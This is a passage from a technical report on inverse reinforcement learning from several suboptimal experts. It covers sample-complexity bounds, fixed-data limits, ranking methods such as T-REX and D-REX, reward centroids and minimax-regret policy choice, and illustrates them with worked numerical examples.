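| 0.01 | 5 | 130,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 520,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.0005 | 10 | 520,000 | 600,000 |

The extra term is the larger one only when π_min is below about 0.0006. With two actions and a δ so small that log(1/δ) far exceeds S, this threshold rises to about 0.005. The factor q₂² makes the guarantee much worse long before π_min falls to either value.

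The lower bounds don't show that the extra queries are necessary. The first bound is 5,200 in every row. The second applies only when π_min is above 0.05, and there it is less than 60, so the weaker expert's term never dominates the proven minimum at this declared bound.

These formulas show how the number of queries scales, but they aren't useful for planning an experiment. At η = 0.1, the worked case gives 130,000 queries per state-action pair, and the constants in the proof are much larger. For a problem the size of the forest-management test, with ten states, two actions and η = δ = 0.1, the full expression for m requires at least roughly 300 million queries per pair (also a derived figure). The test used these settings, but policy iteration produces deterministic experts, so π_min was 1, and the accurate estimates don't show how many queries rare actions require.

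### A smaller set is not easier to estimate

The first lower bound shows that, in the worst case, observing weaker experts doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, however many there are, even though they can shrink the feasible set greatly. In the published proof, every weaker expert copies the optimal one and so adds no information. The proof therefore doesn't show whether more informative experts would help.

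A short derivation shows that weaker experts wouldn't help in the problems with the tilted transition probabilities. The reward that separates the two possible sets can be an uninformative one, which no weaker expert can exclude. Which rewards are uninformative depends on the transition probabilities, so the analyst still has to estimate those as precisely as without the weaker experts.

The main analysis counts each query once, even though it returns an action from every expert. If the analyst counts each expert's actions separately, the second lower bound applies to each weaker expert, and the total grows in proportion to the number of weaker experts. In the worked case at η = 0.1, the analyst needs about 7,500 actions from each weaker expert, compared with 5.2 million simulator queries. For a racing team, the drivers' actions could still be more expensive to collect, because drivers' time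 costs more than simulated laps. The team would also have to put each driver in every state, including states that the driver would never reach alone.

### When the data are fixed

In many applications, the analyst has only recorded data and cannot query a simulator to fill the gaps. Some gaps make the feasible set impossible to estimate.

*Reward Compatibility* gives a two-step example. In the first state, action 1 leads to a state with reward 0, and action 2 leads either to that same state or to one with reward 1. Every recorded trajectory takes action 1, so even infinitely many recordings would not show where action 2 leads. The expert's suboptimality gap under this reward is 0 if action 2 leads to the same state and 1 otherwise, so the gap cannot be determined from the recordings. Lazzati and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that the feasible set itself cannot always be determined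 from such recordings either.

Their remedy is to calculate, for each reward, the best and worst compatibility with the expert under any transition probabilities that agree with the data. If the analyst has declared only an upper limit on the gap, a reward certainly belongs to the feasible set when its largest possible gap is within that limit, and certainly doesn't when its smallest possible gap exceeds it. The remaining rewards are undecided until someone records the missing actions.

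For one suboptimal expert whose gap lies in a known range, *Reward Compatibility* gives an algorithm that needs of the order of

H⁴ log(1/δ) (S + log(1/δ)) / (η² d_min)

recorded trajectories of H steps to estimate the transition probabilities well enough. Here d_min is the smallest probability with which the recorded policy reaches any state-action pair that it reaches at all, at a given step. If the recordings cover 40 pairs evenly at every step, 1/d_min is 40, the same as S × A. The rate is then worse than the corresponding one for active exploration only by a factor of H log(1/δ). If the rarest pair has a probability of 0.1%, the requirement is 25 times larger. The accuracy η also has a different meaning here, because it limits the error in each reward's compatibility instead of the distance between two sets. Zhao and colleagues also studied learning from a fixed batch of demonstrations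 in 2024.

Recordings from a large environment will usually miss some states. *Reward Compatibility* proves that these gaps can prevent accurate estimation of the feasible set, even when rewards have a very simple form. Suppose action 1 earns the same unknown amount θ in each of 1,000 states, and action 2 earns nothing. If an optimal expert always takes action 1, θ is between 0 and 1. If the expert takes action 2 in just one state and action 1 in the rest, θ must be 0. The analyst therefore has to check all 1,000 states to distinguish the two cases.

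The paper proves the same requirement for suboptimal experts, but in this example it matters only if the estimate must be extremely accurate. Suppose all the states are equally likely, θ can range from −1 to 1, and the expert's average gap is at most 0.1. If the expert always takes action 1, θ lies between −0.1 and 1. If the expert deviates in one state, the lower end moves to −0.1001. These numbers are this report's own calculation from the sets in the proof. For most purposes, the analyst could ignore one unseen state. Declaring a positive bound on the gap can therefore make the set much less sensitive to missing data.

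An analyst with only a few candidate rewards needs fewer expert trajectories. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and doesn't depend on the number of states. Finding the best achievable return under each candidate still requires data about the whole environment.

### Fixed data from several suboptimal experts

Kim and colleagues use recorded demonstrations from several suboptimal experts, but they do not bound the distance between the estimated joint set and the true one. They cite earlier bounds on the error in each expert's occupancy measure. Poiani and colleagues leave fixed datasets to future work. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no sampling bound for fixed datasets from several suboptimal experts, though it may have missed one.

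Suppose the transition probabilities are known and the estimate of expert k's occupancy measure has a total absolute error of at most e_k, summed over all state-action pairs. Since no reward exceeds 1, the estimate of the expert's gap is off by at most e_k under every reward. An analyst who raises each declared bound from ε_k to ε_k + e_k therefore keeps every truly feasible reward and admits none under which expert k's true gap exceeds ε_k + 2e_k. This guarantee is partial because it bounds the gaps but not the Hausdorff distance, which can be much larger when the constant in Hoffman's theorem is large.

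Part of the error e_k comes from cutting trajectories off early, and recording more trajectories cannot remove it. With the 40 steps and γ = 0.95 of the grid-world test by Kim and colleagues, the estimate leaves out 13% of the discounted weight, which is more than the declared bound of 0.1. Every expert in that grid has reached the goal by step 40, so an analyst could assign the missing weight to the goal. A task without a natural end would need longer recordings.

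## How can uninformative rewards be excluded, and a reward or policy chosen?

Declared bounds never exclude uninformative rewards, because every expert is optimal under such rewards. To exclude them, the analyst needs to know that one policy is worse than another by some definite amount. Without that knowledge, the analyst can use a rule to choose one of the remaining rewards, or choose a policy directly without choosing a reward.

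### Experts who lose at least some amount

Poiani and colleagues prove a second version of their main theorem for an analyst who observes an optimal expert and knows that weaker expert i loses at least L_i from every state. The action losses must then satisfy

Σ_s N_i(s′,s) Σ_a π_i(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≥ L_i

for every starting state s′. The left-hand side is the value the weaker expert loses, as in the version with upper limits. Under an uninformative reward every action loss is zero, so any positive L_i excludes it.

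Suppose the optimal expert in the two-action example takes action 1, and a weaker expert takes action 2 and earns between 0.3 and 0.5 less reward. The feasible rewards then satisfy 0.3 ≤ r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.5. They make up 12% of the unit square, and all of them clearly favour action 1. If the weaker expert instead earns at least 0.9 less, the feasible rewards make up only 0.5% of the square.

Lower limits provide less information about individual actions than upper limits do. If a sum of nonnegative terms is at most 0.5, each term is at most 0.5, but a sum of at least 0.5 may come from a single term. Suppose the earlier agent makes two decisions in a row at γ = 0.9, and the weaker expert gets both wrong and loses at least 0.5 from each state. The second action loss must then be at least 0.5. If it is 0.56 or more, its discounted value alone meets the 0.5 limit at the first state, so the first action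 loss can be zero.

Requiring a minimum performance gap between the experts in every state can also be too strict. In Poiani and colleagues' version of the two-action example, the decision leads to a second state where both experts act alike. The gap there is zero under every reward, so no reward could satisfy a positive lower limit. Applying the limit to the average gap over the starting states avoids this problem.

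A lower limit on an expert's suboptimality gap is much harder to use when no expert is known to be optimal. If the analyst knows that d₁ is the best occupancy measure, expert i's gap is r · (d₁ − d_i), which is linear in r, so requiring a gap of at least L adds one linear inequality. Otherwise the best policy depends on r, and the gap is the maximum of r · (d − d_i) over the occupancy measures d of all policies. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the gap under the average of two rewards is at most the average of their gaps, and may be smaller. If both rewards satisfy an upper limit, their average therefore does too, but it may violate a lower limit that both satisfy.

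For example, suppose there are three actions, and an expert takes action 3, whose reward is at least 0.3 below that of the best action. The rewards (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) are both feasible because the gap is 0.4 in each. Their average, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), is not feasible because its gap is only 0.2. The analyst knows that another action is better than action 3 but not which one, so the feasible set consists of one piece where action 1 is better by at least 0.3 and another where action 2 is. In larger problems, there could be one such piece for each deterministic policy.

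### Comparisons, rankings and failures

A comparison between two observed experts avoids this difficulty because it names the better policy. Kim and colleagues write the knowledge that expert i outperforms expert j by at least ε_ij as

r · (d_i − d_j) ≥ ε_ij,

which is linear whether or not anyone is optimal.

Kim and colleagues measure the effect by the range of a reward, which is the return of the best policy minus the return of the worst. An uninformative reward has a range of zero. The margins add up along a chain of comparisons, so if five experts are ranked and each beats the next by 0.05, the range is at least 0.2. This guarantees that the choice of policy matters under a surviving reward, but not that the best policy under that reward is the right one.

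Comparisons between experts can also help identify the right policy. The earlier expert with the 90-to-10 split and a bound of 0.1 left a recovery error of 0.11. Suppose this expert's return is known to be at least 0.05 higher than that of an expert who always takes action 2. The difference between their returns is 0.9(r₁ − r₂), so r₁ − r₂ is at least about 0.056. Action 1 is then best under every reward that remains feasible, and the recovery error is zero even though neither expert is optimal.

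A margin between the experts keeps feasible rewards away from constant ones, which an ordering alone does not do. If the analyst knows only that the first expert is at least as good as the second, then r₁ ≥ r₂ and the recovery error is still zero, but constant rewards remain feasible because they make the experts tie. Even a strict ranking admits rewards arbitrarily close to constant, because mixing a reward with a constant one preserves the order of the experts.

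A complete ranking can still reduce the set considerably. Five experts can be ranked in 120 ways. If each ranking held under an equal share of the rewards, learning the true one would leave one reward in 120. Treating the ten pairwise comparisons as independent would suggest one in 1,024, which is too optimistic, because some comparisons follow from others. (These figures are derived here and are only a rough guide, since real experts often resemble one another.)

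T-REX, the ranking method of Brown, Goo and colleagues, replaces hard inequalities with a likelihood. It models the probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i as exp(r(j)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))], where r(i) and r(j) are the trajectories' total rewards. A constant reward gives a probability of 50% for every comparison between trajectories of equal length, so any reward that orders them correctly fits better. But the fit keeps improving as the gap between their total rewards grows. Given one comparison in which action 1 beats action 2, the best-fitting reward in the unit square is (1, 0), however small the true difference. The size of the fitted difference therefore comes from the limits on the reward, and the ranking supports only its sign.

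D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum's paper on automatic rankings, doesn't need people to rank behaviour. It clones the demonstrator's policy, adds noise and treats noisier behaviour as worse. This is reasonable for a competent demonstrator, but if the demonstrator always took the wrong action, noise would improve the behaviour and the ranking would be backwards. A correct ranking can rule out the ties between good and bad policies that Brown, Goo and Niekum found in rewards learned from an optimal expert. However, Kim and colleagues point out that the theory behind both ranking methods guarantees better performance under certain conditions but doesn't guarantee recovery of the set of rewards that make the right policy optimal.

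Failed demonstrations also provide contrast. Kim and colleagues credit Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016) with showing that they can reduce ambiguity when combined with successful ones. In a feasible set, a crash and a clean lap give one comparison, and the parts of the track that both drivers handle identically cancel out. If the drivers differ at two corners, the comparison doesn't show which corner caused the crash. A failure on its own gives only a lower limit on the suboptimality gap, and the set may again split into pieces.

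### Penalising actions nobody takes

When no such information exists, Kim and colleagues suggest penalising state-action pairs that none of the experts visit. The penalty requires the linear programme's inequality Mᵀv ≥ r to hold with at least δ to spare on every unvisited pair. They prove that any policy that spends a share x of its discounted behaviour on those pairs then has a gap of at least

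δx − (smallest declared bound).

This guarantee is empty unless δ exceeds the smallest declared bound, because x is at most 1. The penalty itself is weak, not only the proof, because the programme doesn't force v to be the optimal value function. A solver can therefore satisfy the penalty by raising v everywhere and using up the slack in the declared bounds. If m′ is the largest share that any policy can place on unvisited pairs, a short duality argument shows that constant rewards remain feasible exactly when δm′ is at most the smallest bound. If one expert is optimal, its bound is zero, so any positive δ excludes constant rewards as long as some policy can reach an unvisited pair.

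Suppose there are three actions, and two experts take actions 1 and 2, each with a bound of 0.1. The constant reward still fits at δ = 0.1 but not at δ = 0.15, where action 3 must be at least 0.05 worse than actions 1 and 2.

Nothing in the demonstrations justifies that conclusion. Experts may avoid an action because it is bad, because they don't know about it, or because they never had an occasion to use it. The earlier problem with true rewards (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) shows the danger. The two experts there take actions 2 and 3, each with a bound of 0.3, and nobody takes action 1, which is the best. Any δ above 0.05 excludes the true reward, but constant rewards survive until δ exceeds 0.3. So between 0.05 and 0.3 the penalty removes the right answer and keeps the useless ones. (These thresholds are derived from the penalised constraints.)

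The same could happen in the grid with teleporting portals, where the early experts leave most of the useful portals unvisited. The penalty is much safer when one expert is optimal, because an action that expert never takes cannot be strictly better. Even then, the chosen size of δ could exclude a true reward under which the unvisited action is nearly as good.

### Choosing one reward

Choosing arbitrarily among the remaining rewards is risky. Suppose one expert takes action 1, another takes action 2, and each is suboptimal by at most 0.1. The reward (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) is feasible, and an agent trained on it takes action 3. But (0.5, 0.5, 0) is also feasible, and if it is the true reward, the agent loses 0.5, five times the most that either expert could lose.

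Kim and colleagues' rule is to choose the reward that maximises

r · (average of the experts' occupancy measures − d_base),

where d_base belongs to a baseline policy that the analyst believes is much worse. Unlike the coverage penalty, this uses a belief about a specific policy. If the baseline takes action 3 in the example just given, the rule sets r₃ to zero and excludes (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). It has no preference about how to divide the reward between actions 1 and 2, as long as the difference is at most 0.1.

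The rule worked well in their experiments, but its result depends on features that have little to do with the true reward. The objective is linear, so the rule favours rewards on the edge of the feasible set. With one expert who takes action 1 and a baseline that picks either action at random, it returns (1, 0), which exaggerates the difference between the actions just as a margin rule does. The average also depends on how many experts take each action. If two experts take action 2 and one takes action 1, all with bounds of 0.1, the rule returns a reward that is 0.1 higher for action 2 under the same random baseline. The bounds do keep this gap from growing, however many more experts take action 2.

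Kim and colleagues suggest using the random policy as the baseline when no natural one exists. This fails in the two-action example with one expert on each action. The average of the two experts is the same even mixture of actions as the random policy, so the objective is zero for every reward and the rule can return a constant reward.

Another option is to take the middle of the feasible set instead of an edge. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for the policy with the smallest loss averaged over all feasible rewards. The best achievable return under each reward doesn't depend on the policy chosen, so minimising the average loss means maximising the average return. Because return is linear in the reward, this also maximises the return under the average reward, or centroid.

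The average reward, or centroid, depends on how the analyst bounds the set. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if every entry of the reward ranges from −1 to 1, some policies can be optimal under a larger share of the rewards than others, which favours them before anyone has seen a demonstration. They remove this bias by limiting the values and action losses instead of the rewards. For one deterministic optimal expert who visits every state, the centroid then assigns 1 to the expert's action in each state and 0 to every other action.

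This result follows from the formula for feasible rewards. The values V range symmetrically around zero, so the shaping component averages to zero. Each unknown action loss averages to half its upper limit, and that limit is the same for every action. After rescaling, the average reward therefore only distinguishes the expert's action from the others.

One advantage is that the analyst doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Seeing the expert once in each state the expert reaches is enough to recover the centroid exactly. If there are ten states and the rarest appears in 10% of trajectories, their theorem requires about 53 trajectories for 95% confidence, provided each has at least ten steps.

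However, the centroid contains almost no information beyond the policy. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the agent largely repeated the actions it had seen. The two-button example shows how this can fail. For an entropy-regularised expert, the centroid is log π(a|s), which corresponds to w = 0, so the reward is assigned to the buttons instead of to state 2. If the buttons swap functions, an agent that maximises this reward moves to state 1 and stays there. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier work had found this reward unreliable in new environments, but they defend it as the choice with the smallest average error when the analyst has no further information.

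Their formulas cover one expert, but an analyst could average over a joint set in the same way. With experts on both actions and bounds of 0.1, the joint set is symmetric around r₁ = r₂, so its centroid is (0.5, 0.5), which is an uninformative reward. This centroid summarizes the evidence fairly, because every policy has the same average loss over the set.

### Choosing a policy by its worst loss

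The analyst can also choose a policy without settling on a reward. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "regret" for a policy's suboptimality gap under a reward. The minimax-regret policy has the smallest worst-case regret over a set of rewards. Rewards that are uninformative in the environment where the agent will act don't affect this choice, because every policy has zero regret under them.

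Copying an expert limits the worst-case regret without any calculation. If the agent copies expert k, its regret under any reward equals expert k's suboptimality gap. That gap is at most ε_k under every surviving reward, and also under the true reward if the declared bound is correct. An analyst who has observed several experts can copy the one with the smallest bound.

Mixing the experts' policies can give a smaller worst-case loss than copying one expert. In the two-action example with both bounds at 0.1, r₁ − r₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so copying either expert could lose up to 0.1. An even mixture takes the worse action half the time, so its expected loss is at most 0.05. This is half the general upper bound for a mixture, which is the weighted average of the experts' bounds (0.1 here), because no single reward makes both experts lose 0.1.

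With unequal bounds, the best mixture leans towards the expert with the smaller one. The table compares three policies when expert 1 has a bound of 0.1 and expert 2 a bound of 0.3. The averages treat every reward along the line r₁ + r₂ = 1 as equally likely, and all the figures are derived from the definitions:

| Policy | Worst loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copy expert 1 | 0.1 | 0.013 |
| Take action 1 three times in four | 0.075 | 0.038 |
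| Copy expert 2 | 0.3 | 0.113 |

The mixture reduces the worst loss by a quarter but triples the average loss. Lazzati and Metelli criticise worst-case rules for this kind of caution. Someone who can tolerate a loss of 0.1 would do better to copy expert 1.

The safest policy may include an action that no expert takes. In the problem with true rewards (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), copying either expert can lose 0.3. Taking action 1 about 19% of the time and dividing the rest equally between actions 2 and 3 reduces the worst-case loss to 0.24. The recovery error in that problem was 0.65, so a policy can be fairly safe even when the reward remains very uncertain.

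Hedging relies on more of the declared bounds than copying does. The limit on the loss from copying expert 1 requires only expert 1's bound to be correct, but the limit for a mixture that exploits the joint set requires the true reward to be in that set, and one bound that is too small can exclude it. Suppose both bounds are 0.1 but action 1 is better by 0.2. Copying expert 1 loses nothing, while the even mixture loses 0.1, twice its supposed maximum.

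Finding the minimax-regret policy can also require a lot of computation. Even finding a fixed policy's worst loss means maximising a convex function of the reward, which Lazzati and Metelli describe as computationally hard in general. Solving one linear programme for each deterministic rival policy is practical only in small problems. The reward set must also be bounded, or the worst loss could be infinite, and the choice of bounds affects which policy is best.

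The guarantee for copying applies only in the environment where the experts acted. If the dynamics change, the analyst must calculate each loss with the new transition probabilities. In the two-button example, suppose the analyst knows only that w lies between 0 and 1. After the buttons swap functions, the button that now leads to state 2 is better if w = 1, and the other is better by the same amount if w = 0. The centroid makes the agent keep pressing the old buttons, which is the worst possible policy if w = 1. The minimax-regret policy presses each button half the time and loses at most half as much.
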